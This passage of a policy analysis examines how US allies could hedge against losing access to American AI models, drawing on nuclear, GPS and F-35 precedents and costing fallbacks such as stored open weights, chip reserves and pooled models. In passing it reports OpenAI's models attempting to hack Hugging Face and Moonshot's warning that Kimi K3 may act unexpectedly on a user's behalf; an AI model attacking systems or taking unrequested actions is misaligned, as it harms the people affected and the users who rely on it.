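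The United States also made a concession in 2007, when it decided to buy future GPS satellites that could not add the errors. This was more convincing than a promise not to use the feature, though it did not affect local jamming.

Britain had helped to fund and build Galileo, but in 2018 the EU decided that British companies could no longer do the most sensitive security work on it after Brexit. The British government announced that it would build its own system, at an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the plan in 2020 after spending about £90 million on studies. Allies that build a shared system to escape dependence can still leave a former member dependent.

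### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey lost access to the American F-35 because of the way it had hedged. It was a partner in the stealth fighter, which several allies developed and manufactured together. It had planned to buy 100 and had invested about $1.4 billion, and its companies made more than 900 of the parts.

Turkey also wanted air defence missiles, but it had failed to agree with Washington on the price of the American Patriot system and on how much of the technology it would receive. Relations were already poor, partly because the United States was arming Kurdish forces in Syria that Turkey considered terrorists. In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the Russian S-400 instead.

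American officials feared that an S-400 radar operating near F-35s would help Russia learn how to detect them. They warned Turkey repeatedly, stopped deliveries of F-35 equipment in April 2019, and in June gave Turkey until the end of July to cancel its S-400 purchase. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July. Five days later the White House announced that Turkey was out of the F-35 programme, and in December 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on the Turkish defence procurement agency.

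Unlike Britain in 1946, Turkey knew what it had to do to keep its access. Its government may have doubted that the United States would carry out the threat against a NATO member that made so many of the aircraft's parts. The United States moved that work elsewhere anyway, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $600 million. Making the parts gave Turkey some leverage, but not enough to outweigh what Washington saw as a danger to the aircraft.

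Finding a replacement for the F-35 has been slow. Turkey had been planning its own fighter, the KAAN, since 2010, but the prototype didn't fly until February 2024, and it used American engines. In October 2025 Turkey agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain for about £8 billion. The Typhoon is capable but lacks the F-35's stealth.

### Warning, cost and delay

The table compares the main cases. Unless otherwise noted, the years run from the decision to build a substitute until it first worked.

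| Case | Warning time | Cost of the substitute | Years to build it | Effect on the alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the McMahon Act | About a year of failing talks | Nearly £100 million by 1951 | Almost 6 | Distrust until 1958, then closer cooperation |
| Britain and Skybolt | Weeks, after earlier rumours | British submarines and warheads, plus the price of American missiles | More than 5 | A short crisis, then deeper British dependence |
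| France's nuclear force | None needed; the United States had never shared its weapons | Far more than planned | About 8 to the first armed bombers, 18 to a credible force | France left NATO's military command in 1966 but stayed in the alliance |
| Europe and GPS | No cut-off, but one was always possible | More than €10 billion by 2016 | 17 | A dispute that both sides settled in 2004 |
| Turkey and the F-35 | More than a year | About £8 billion for 20 Typhoons, plus the cost of the KAAN | 14 from the start of the KAAN to its first flight | American sanctions; Turkey stayed in NATO |

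Every substitute in the table took at least five years, and no ally had nearly that much warning. Britain did best after 1946 because it had started planning before Congress acted and its scientists brought home what they had learned in America. Europe never faced a cut-off, so it could tolerate delays.

None of these disputes ended an alliance, even when the ally's substitute annoyed the United States. That is mildly encouraging for a government considering a hedge, but the sample is biased. Allies that lost a technology and went without it, or that gave up an idea because their protector would have objected, have left less of a record.

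### How AI differs from warheads and satellites

Reproducing an existing AI capability gets cheaper quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over six years, roughly the time Britain needed to build its bomb, that would cut the requirement by a factor of about 500, before counting any improvement in chips. They estimate that by 2026 a developer could reproduce, for less than $10 million, a 2023 model that had cost tens of millions to train. Galileo saw no similar savings, since each satellite cost about as much as it would have if the Americans had not launched theirs first.

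An ally cut off from the best models would also find them increasingly expensive to match. The cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and five more years at that rate would raise it more than 500-fold. Growth probably can't stay that fast for so long, because power and capital are already limiting it. But even with much slower growth, a programme that planned to match today's best model in five years would still be well behind the leading models when it finished.

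Nuclear technology also advanced while allies were trying to catch up. The United States tested a thermonuclear device a month after Britain's first atomic test in 1952. But a deterrent does not need to match the best one. Britain's Polaris submarines stayed in service until 1996 because an old warhead could still destroy a city. Some AI work doesn't need the best model either. A model that translates documents well today will still do so in five years. Cyber defence is different because attackers' models keep improving. An ally can therefore adopt something like the British or French approach for ordinary government work at a modest price, but neither approach would keep it at the frontier.

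Private ownership gives companies, as well as governments, the power to end an ally's supply. After 1946 the American government controlled nuclear technology, so an ally had to persuade only the president and Congress. An AI company also answers to its shareholders and creditors. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading developers commercially fragile because they have raised and borrowed far more than they earn. A developer could withdraw a model because it cost too much and the developer had something better, as McNamara did when he cancelled Skybolt.

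Companies can also help foreign customers, because they want the revenue. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. The industry lobbied against the rules, the knowledge spread through publications and free software, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. But that campaign took years, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost access in June 2026 the same evening the company received its order.

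Encryption is also the best precedent for technology that can be copied. A government that knew exactly how an atomic bomb worked still had to build plants to produce the material for it, and British engineers struggled with this long after British physicists understood the science. A copied set of model weights, by contrast, works immediately on suitable chips. A cut-off is therefore largely useless against copies of open weights that an ally already has.

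The supplier of a closed model has a strong reason never to let the weights leave its control. American officers had to fit locks to warheads because the warheads were at allied bases. A closed model that runs on the developer's own computers needs no such lock, since the ally never has the model. When Congress ended nuclear sharing in 1946, Britain kept what its scientists knew and used it to build a bomb. If an ally that has only rented a closed model is cut off, it keeps the answers it received, some experience of using the model, and whatever else it built in advance.

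## Fallbacks a dependent ally can hold

A fallback lets a state keep using a capability after its main supplier stops providing it. A dependent ally can rent models from a second supplier, store open weights and the machines to run them, stockpile chips, train a national model, or share the cost of a regional one. The cheapest option needs little more than a contract and some testing, and the most expensive can cost billions.

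Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, ranks the risks to a buyer of foreign AI by severity. A supplier might raise its prices or stop offering the full-strength model. It might limit supply, because the chips that serve foreign customers could also serve domestic ones or train new models. Or it might cut the ally off completely. Leicht argues that governments should decide which of these risks they are guarding against before spending anything. Building a national data centre is an expensive way to guard against a price rise, and having several vendors helps little if one government can give orders to all of them.

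### A second foreign supplier

The June 2026 order named only Anthropic, so a ministry that also had a working OpenAI account could have carried on. Buying Fable through two cloud companies would not have provided a fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers of the big cloud platforms lost the models at the same moment as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic.

The extra contract costs little if the ministry pays only for what it uses. Most of the expense is in making the switch work, because staff write instructions and build tools around how one model behaves, and another may respond differently. Leicht recommends that governments build or buy the connecting software independently of any developer, so that they can replace the model underneath it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend practicing the switch regularly and, where a developer will agree, signing contracts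 that require notice and a transition period. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told the national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers.

A second American supplier also protects against price rises, technical failures and bankruptcy, but not against an order that covers every American developer. Woodward and Rogoyski would prefer the two suppliers to be in different producer countries. They count only the United States and China as producers, so an American ally's second supplier would be Chinese, and the ally would be sending its officials' questions to the country it most wants to keep them from. Mistral or Cohere would avoid that problem, but their models are weaker.

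### Stored open weights and the machines to run them

An ally that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them whatever happens to the developer. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the weights locally, since a government can close a download site as easily as an online service. They also advise owning enough computing capacity to run the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence that lets others run it on their own infrastructure, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

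The Kimi K3 file is 1.56 terabytes, a little over half the size it would be at one byte per parameter, because Moonshot stores many of the weights in a compact number format. According to a user's post on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the practical minimum for running it is eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or sixteen of its B200s. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, has published a way to run the model on eight of its own chips. An ally can therefore switch chip makers, but both companies are under US jurisdiction.

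Kimi K3 also runs on older chips. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 of Nvidia's H100s at $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year for one copy running continuously. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving the model. One copy might be enough for a small team of specialists, but a government with tens of thousands of users would need many. A hundred copies at Hyperstack's price would cost $56 million a year.

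Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic machines for running open or licensed models cost from tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language or a particular field adds less than $10 million, and testing models and training people to operate them adds tens of millions a year. Together, these cost far less than competing at the frontier.

Advertised prices for open models can understate what a ministry would pay to keep one in reserve. At developers' advertised prices, a long test run that cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus models cost an estimated $46 on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A developer can charge so little partly because many customers share its machines, whereas a ministry that keeps machines idle for an emergency pays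 for them all year.

Stored weights protect an ally against the withdrawal of a closed model, even a withdrawal that lasts for years. They don't protect against a halt in chip deliveries, which would gradually leave the ally without replacement chips, and they don't improve unless somebody trains a better version.

### How far the fallback trails the frontier

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. The results matter to defenders too, because a model that can exploit a flaw can also help show which flaws need fixing first. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests.

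ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets in turning a flaw it has been told about into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for such work, scored 24 per cent. The most damaging result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

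The other test, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts, far less often than the best closed models. The network has about 20 computers, and the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5.

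The evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The scores therefore overstate what an ally would lose if it lost access to Fable, which is more heavily safeguarded, and are a better measure of what it would lose without Mythos. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench.

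The gap was much smaller on everyday work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broad comparison of text answers by the evaluator Arena, while costing 40 per cent less. It also beat Fable 5 at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that visitors see. A ministry that uses AI to draft and translate could have switched to Kimi K3 in July and lost little. Its cyber defenders would have lost much more, but they would still have had something useful. Hugging Face used open-weight models that month to help fend off a hacking attempt by OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

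The gap can also be measured by how long ago a closed model first did as well, which depends on the test. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in April CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier overall. On a set of short cyber tasks, AISI found that DeepSeek's model matched a closed one released only five months earlier. In July, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind on cyber work, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

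Newer open models have kept up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability to compare them with closed models on public sale. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because time had passed without a better open model, and an ally's stored copy falls further behind in the same way.

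Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Mistral published the weights of a trillion-parameter model, Large 4, in October. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of all other open-weight models, so an ally that chooses Ergo or Large 4 because of where it comes from gives up some ability, about three months of progress in Ergo's case.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the newer Kimi model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Two months after ENISA finally got access to Mythos 5, anyone could download a model that performed similarly on these tests. But Anthropic had by then moved on to Mythos 5.2, so an agency relying on open weights would have been catching up with June's model in November. That may be good enough for checking old software,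 but it is less reassuring if attackers have a newer model.

### Why Chinese weights are an awkward hedge

The best open weights come from China, which causes three problems for an American ally.

An ally that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines keeps its data out of China, but it can't fully check what Moonshot trained the model to do. Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a proposal from the Little Tech Association, an American group of start-up founders and companies. Under it, government buyers could apply stricter security rules to models that a foreign adversary controls or operates remotely, but not to public weights that run on domestic machines without continuing foreign control. That distinction is sensible for most office work, but a defence ministry would still have doubts about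 how the model was trained.

The American government might also object. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding the firms to the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, in June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that people in Silicon Valley argued over whether Washington should ban Chinese open models after Kimi K3 appeared. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others signed a statement in July defending open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. Both sides had commercial reasons, since open models compete with what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs them.

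By mid-October Washington had not blacklisted the Chinese developers over their models. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) describes a narrower approach of procurement bans, technical defences against copying and support for American open models. None of these measures forbids an ally's ministry from running Kimi K3. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if the United States starts to regulate which open models its allies may use, it could control both an ally's main supply and its fallback.

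American rules aimed at China can also weaken the fallback for allies. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres abroad that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers rent some of those data centres. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026) reports that GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that Moonshot's next release could also be late. If so, an ally relying on Chinese weights would wait longer for an update.

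Beijing may also restrict the supply of Chinese models. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. A social media account linked to Chinese state television said foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The controls would apply when a company transfers or licenses the technology, or installs it on servers abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). An ally would therefore keep the online service, which exposes its data and which China could switch off, but would need Beijing's approval to get the weights it wants as insurance.

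So far China appears to be supervising open releases rather than stopping them. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within days of the proposal. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports that the same state-linked account said companies can continue to commercialise their models as usual. Moonshot published the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights two weeks later. But China's attitude could change, for instance if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Leicht asks why Beijing would keep giving away its best models once other countries had come to depend on them.

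That objection applies only to future models. The easiest precaution is to download each good release as it appears, including Ergo and Large 4, and decide later which to run. Ergo is a useful hedge against the United States even though it comes from an American company, because Washington cannot recall downloaded copies, just as Beijing cannot recall those of Kimi K3.

### Stockpiled chips

A reserve of chips protects against a halt in deliveries. The ally could use the chips to replace machines that fail, or to expand its own service quickly after losing a foreign one, but it would still need a model to run on them.

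Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a large cluster implies $30,000 to $50,000 per installed chip. A reserve of a thousand chips would therefore cost $30 million to $50 million and could run about fifteen copies of Kimi K3 at the deployment size Moonshot recommends. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, suggests that Europe, Japan and South Korea buy and maintain such reserves together.

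The ally has to buy fallback chips before it knows it will need them. The November rule that added licence requirements for Thailand took effect three days after the Commerce Department made the text public, which is too short a time to order, install and power a thousand chips.

A government with stored model weights and enough working chips can keep a fixed level of AI capability for as long as the machines last. Leicht argues that a country "can't stockpile AI capability", since running a model takes computing power every time someone uses it. That is true of frontier capability, because the frontier advances while the reserve stays the same. The reserve also loses value quickly, because newer chips do the same work faster and with less electricity. Leaving the chips in boxes wastes most of that value and leaves nobody practised in using them. An ally would do better to let universities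 use them in normal times, on condition that the government can take them back in an emergency.

### National and pooled models

An ally that trains its own model can keep improving it if foreign developers, American or Chinese, stop sharing theirs. The ally also knows what data went into the model and keeps people who can train the next one. The project still needs imported chips, and it has to compete with models that anyone can download for free.

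A leading training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and may cost one to three billion for each model by late 2027, according to the projections Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Many governments could afford a much cheaper programme, but it would produce a model resembling the frontier of a year or more earlier. A stored copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro might well be better.

Leicht's main objection to national champions is that they fail slowly. A government that has put a few hundred million into one will want to wait another year before admitting that the champion can't catch up, and meanwhile it puts off arranging reliable access to foreign models. It may also make civil servants and companies use the national product so that it has customers, which leaves them with worse tools than their competitors. Leicht has also argued for imports from the exporter's side, in a proposal he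 co-wrote for the United States to promote AI exports to its allies. He would still give national developers limited support, as long as it doesn't get in the way of imports.

He also recommends keeping one reasonably good developer in business among close allies, and suggests Mistral as a joint fallback for Europe. Sharing the cost makes a much larger training run possible. Brookings recommends pooling large training runs, computing infrastructure and testing, while each country keeps control of its own applications.

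A pooled model leaves each member depending on the others, as Britain found with Galileo after Brexit. This is easier to solve with model weights than with satellites, because every member can keep a complete copy on its own machines. A partner that quarrels with the group or leaves it then loses future versions but keeps the present one. The members would need to agree on this at the start, before anyone has a reason to refuse.

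### What the national programmes buy

Britain is mostly paying for computing capacity and expertise. Its government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. It announced the plan in January 2025 and within a year had raised capacity from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second). A separate hardware plan includes £750 million for a national supercomputer. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) explains that another £500 million goes to the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in start-ups as a venture capital firm would. A group of British companies is also building an open-weight model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol.

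Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can therefore run and test good models and train modest ones, but it depends on American companies for the best. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain has to manage the remaining risk mainly through diplomacy, since no affordable amount of British hardware would guarantee access to an American model.

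Japan has chosen a field in which it is already strong. Its industrial technology agency selected Noetra, a venture with investment from 44 companies and organisations, to develop models for robots and other machines that work in the physical world. Japanese factories have decades of production data that American developers can't easily obtain. But Noetra's planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and Brookings points out that this exposes it to American jurisdiction. If Washington stopped exports before Nvidia delivered the chips, Japan would have the data and engineers to develop the models but not the planned cluster.

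Several domestic groups compete for public support in South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project. The country's science ministry counts eight Korean models from 2025 on Epoch AI's list of notable models, against 59 American and 35 Chinese, and four more Korean models from the first half of 2026. South Korea can thus train respectable models, though Brookings judges them weaker than the best American and Chinese ones. It also makes much of the memory that AI chips need, but it still buys the processors abroad.

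On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven large shared data centres, which it calls gigafactories. They would receive up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from the EU, and the target for private investment is at least €20 billion. Brookings compares this with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may invest in 2026, and describes member states competing over who will host the sites and whose national champion will lead. The chips will be imported. Mistral, the obvious tenant, relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

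These programmes are typical in how much they depend on American companies. The figures that Woodward and Rogoyski take from the CNAS index imply that more than half of the tracked projects have an American partner. Such projects can still be worthwhile, because an export ban would not switch off Noetra's chips once Nvidia has delivered them. But a government that counts the whole budget as insurance against the United States is overestimating how much insurance it has bought.

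### When a fallback pays

The calculation used earlier for military plans can be adapted to fallbacks. Here *p* is the yearly chance of a withdrawal and *c* the fallback's yearly cost, while *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss without the fallback and *L*<sub>1</sub> the smaller loss with it. The fallback pays for itself if

*p* × (*L*<sub>0</sub> − *L*<sub>1</sub>) > *c*.

Dividing the cost by the saving gives the break-even chance, the lowest yearly *p* at which the fallback is worth buying.

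Suppose a medium-sized ally faces two possible events. In a short outage, one American developer's models are unavailable for 20 days, slightly longer than Anthropic's were in June, and the ally loses €60 million. In a permanent withdrawal, all American models and new chips become unavailable, and the ally loses €20 billion over the following years. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Fallback | Yearly cost | Saving in a short outage | Break-even chance | Saving in a permanent withdrawal | Break-even chance |
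|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second American supplier | €2 million | €50 million | 4% | None | Never pays |
| Stored open weights with domestic machines | €30 million | €40 million | 75% | €8 billion | 0.4% |
| Chip reserve, for an ally that already has weights | €20 million | None | Never pays | €1 billion | 2% |
| Share of a pooled regional model | €100 million | €40 million | Never pays | €10 billion | 1% |
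| National model | €600 million | €40 million | Never pays | €11 billion | 5.5% |

If a short outage has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the second supplier saves an average of €500,000 a year and isn't worth its €2 million cost. At 5 per cent it is just worth the cost, and at 20 per cent it saves €10 million a year. Even at 20 per cent, stored weights save only €8 million a year against short outages and cost €30 million.

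A permanent withdrawal nearly reverses the order. The second American supplier is useless because it disappears too. Stored weights are not worth having if the yearly chance of withdrawal is 0.1 per cent, but they save an average of €80 million if it is 1 per cent. A pooled model breaks even at 1 per cent, while a national model would still lose money at 5 per cent.

The same machines help in both events, so the ally should add the savings together. With a 20 per cent chance of a short outage and a 0.3 per cent chance of a permanent withdrawal, stored weights save an average of €8 million and €24 million respectively. The total is just enough to cover their cost, which neither saving would cover alone.

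The value of a fallback also depends on which others an ally already holds. If it has stored weights, a pooled model reduces the permanent loss by only another €2 billion, so the pooled model's break-even chance rises from 1 to 5 per cent. The break-even chance for a national model rises to 20 per cent. This is a strong argument for buying the cheap fallbacks first, but it would weaken if open releases stopped and the stored models became badly outdated.

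The cost of a fallback should include the supplier's reaction. Suppose that running Chinese weights in government brings a 5 per cent yearly chance of an American response that costs the ally €400 million, which adds an expected €20 million to the yearly cost. If Ergo would provoke no response but would save €7 billion in a permanent withdrawal, compared with €8 billion for the Chinese weights, the ally should prefer Ergo unless it thinks the yearly chance of such a withdrawal is above 2 per cent.

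No government can precisely estimate the chance of a permanent withdrawal, and the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower than its guess. The case for stored weights is one of the more robust results. If the ally has overestimated their benefit by half, the break-even chance rises only to about 0.75 per cent, so they remain a reasonable purchase for a government that takes the danger seriously. The case is stronger if the machines do useful work in normal times, because then only the extra cost over renting the same capacity counts as insurance. A cautious government might also pay somewhat more than the formula allows to avoid a ruinous loss, as households do when they insure against fire.

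The savings depend on the fallback working when it is needed. If a ministry has never moved its software to the stored model, or has too few machines for its users, *L*<sub>1</sub> may be almost as large as *L*<sub>0</sub>, and the ally will have paid for protection it doesn't have. Practicing the switch for one afternoon each year would reveal these problems for a small part of the cost.

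## Mutual dependence, leverage and retaliation

A fallback reduces what an ally loses when its supplier withdraws. An ally can also protect itself by holding something the supplier needs, so that withdrawing would hurt the supplier too. Chatham House calls this approach "specialisation". A middle power invests in one part of the AI supply chain, such as a type of hardware or energy for data centres, and tries to become indispensable there.

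A country can also lose such a position when a foreign company buys the firm that holds it. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now counts the sale as a major strategic loss, though many people saw it at the time as a vote of confidence in British AI. It wants governments to have the power to block similar takeovers.

### What allies could withhold

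No ally has cut off supplies to the American AI industry, so estimates of how soon a stoppage would hurt it have to be based on how factories and data centres use each product.

A Dutch ban on exporting new lithography machines would hurt chipmakers only when they tried to expand. Withdrawing spare parts and engineers would hurt them sooner, probably within months. TSMC in Taiwan, ASML's largest customer, would be among the first to suffer, along with ASML itself. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, notes that less than 1 per cent of the company's 2025 revenue came from Europe.

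Chip factories use Japanese chemicals and silicon wafers every day, and some of the chemicals spoil in storage, so a halt in supply from Japan would disrupt production within weeks or months. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export licensing for three chipmaking materials bound for South Korea. South Korean factories kept running, the South Korean government subsidised the search for substitutes, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. Japan had slowed its exports but not stopped them, so this was only a mild test of how a halt in supply would affect South Korea.

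South Korea's leverage comes from high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. Nvidia can't ship its leading processors without it, so a stoppage would affect American companies as soon as stocks ran down. Micron, an American company, also makes this memory but could not quickly replace Samsung and SK Hynix. A halt at TSMC's factories in Taiwan would do more damage, although its factories in Arizona would keep some production going. But a deliberate halt would bring Taiwan into conflict with the United States, which arms it against China.

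Chatham House describes how the United Arab Emirates used its energy, capital and location to gain access to advanced American models and a place in Stargate, an American data centre venture. A host country could stop a data centre at once by cutting the power, but its own ministries and companies might be among the first to lose service, and the American chips inside would sit idle.

Purchasing power is the slowest form of leverage, because governments could move their spending only as contracts expired. Brookings puts EU public authorities' yearly purchases at about €2 trillion, but AI is a small part of that.

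American law indirectly limits the leverage allies have over the chip supply chain. The foreign direct product rule, which gives Washington power over foreign goods made with American technology, covers ASML's most advanced machines, whose light source comes from San Diego. Washington can use the rule to forbid a sale to a third country, but not to make ASML sell a machine to an American factory. The Dutch government, which issues its own export licences, could therefore in principle refuse to license a sale to the United States. It could not so easily threaten to sell to China instead, though that threat is more tempting. Washington could also block exports of the light sources, which would leave ASML unable to build its best machines for anyone. Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers are similarly exposed because their factories use American equipment.

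The times in the table are rough estimates.

| What the ally holds | How soon a stoppage would hurt | Who would suffer first | The holder's legal freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | Months for servicing, years for new machines | TSMC, other chipmakers and ASML | Can refuse sales; American rules limit sales elsewhere |
| Japanese materials | Weeks to months | Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea | Greater, where a material involves no American technology |
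| Korean memory | Weeks to months | Nvidia and the Korean memory makers | Similar to the Dutch position |
| Taiwanese fabrication | Weeks to months | American chip designers and TSMC | Similar to the Dutch position |
| Data centre sites | At once | Users of the site, including local ones | Wide under the host's own law; new chips still need American licences |
| Customers | Years | American developers | Trade and procurement rules apply, with exceptions for security |

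### Whether mutual dependence restrains both sides

If each side can hurt the other, each has a reason to leave the other's supply alone. Let *S* be what a supplier would lose if its ally retaliated, *r* the chance that the ally really would, and *G* what the supplier expects to gain from a cut-off. The supplier should hold back if

*rS* > *G*.

A threat of retaliation that most officials doubt can still deter if the potential loss is large. Suppose retaliation would cost American companies $20 billion, and Washington valued the concession it wanted at $1 billion. If the chance of retaliation were above 5 per cent, the expected loss from a cut-off would exceed the value of the concession.

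Leverage protects an ally only if someone in the supplier's government considers it before acting, so it does little against a hurried order like the one in June 2026.

An ally's leverage also works slowly. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to its models in an evening, whereas a ban on new lithography machines might take a year or more to hurt companies in California. In the meantime the ally would have to manage without American AI, and its voters might lose patience first. An ally with stored weights and the computers to run them could hold out longer, so a fallback makes its leverage more useful.

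The threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would hurt the ally so much. A South Korean government that stopped memory exports would damage two of its largest companies and hold up the processors that its own AI projects are waiting for. It would also be quarrelling with a country that keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea. Casteels makes a similar point about the Netherlands, which has far fewer ways to replace American markets and components than the United States has to get around a Dutch refusal. A smaller step, such as processing licences slowly, would be easier to believe and would do less damage.

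Allies would have more leverage if they acted together, because Washington could not then turn to one for what another withheld. Chatham House sees pooling as valuable mainly because it is harder to isolate one member of a group. But each government would prefer that another country's companies bear the cost. Export control is a national power within the EU, and Casteels observes that Washington prefers to deal with one government at a time.

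The Netherlands has twice given way to American pressure over ASML's exports to China, even though the company had a monopoly both times. In 2019, after the prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House, his government withdrew the licence to export ASML's most advanced machines. In 2023 it restricted some older ones as well. Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* reports that during the talks over the 2023 restrictions the Americans even brought up their support for Ukraine, and that the Dutch could not expect much help from the EU.

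The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. If they did not, the United States would extend its own controls to any machine with even one American component. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

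The Dutch have resisted more openly this time. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the country "will not be dictated to". A week later, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026), from a Chinese state outlet with its own interest in the dispute. Sjoerdsma is lobbying against the bill with the European Commission, Germany and France. If it passes, he plans both to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026).

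The EU could retaliate through its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows tariffs and other countermeasures against a country that uses economic pressure on a member state. Innovation Origins describes a motion by the Dutch MP Laurens Dassen to invoke it over earlier American restrictions on ASML. Tariffs would spread the cost of retaliation across Europe, which may make them a more believable threat than a Dutch ban on sales of ASML's machines.

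Using a chokepoint also gives its target a reason to build around it. The Centre for European Reform (2024) says China is spending vast sums on its own chipmaking supply chain because it knows its reliance on Western technology is a weakness. China's results have been mixed, partly because ASML coordinates about 5,000 direct suppliers. American companies would also find it hard to build their own supply chain, but they would start with the San Diego light source and much of the other equipment already in the United States.

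Brookings lists what Europe, Japan and South Korea supply to the American technology industry, then warns that these positions "should not be treated as instruments of pressure". Presenting them that way would invite a confrontation the allies want to avoid. Even a carefully worded joint effort might lead Washington to attach conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contract terms, impose trade measures on semiconductors or use security ties to keep countries from joining. A draft State Department letter asking Pax Silica members to stay out of conflicting initiatives makes such a response more plausible.

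Brookings also recommends making mutual dependence "more visible", but a supplier may find it hard to tell a reminder from a threat. The clearest difference is that a threat comes with a demand. An ally that publishes a map of the supply chain and asks for nothing is trying to preserve present arrangements. If it links memory exports to a tariff cut, it is trying to change them, and the supplier must either concede publicly or test whether the ally will carry out its threat. The Brookings advice is sound for an ally with a working supply relationship, because its control of a chokepoint can deter the supplier without anyone mentioning it. The advice is less useful to an ally that has already lost access and needs to give the supplier a reason to restore it.

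### The hedging spiral

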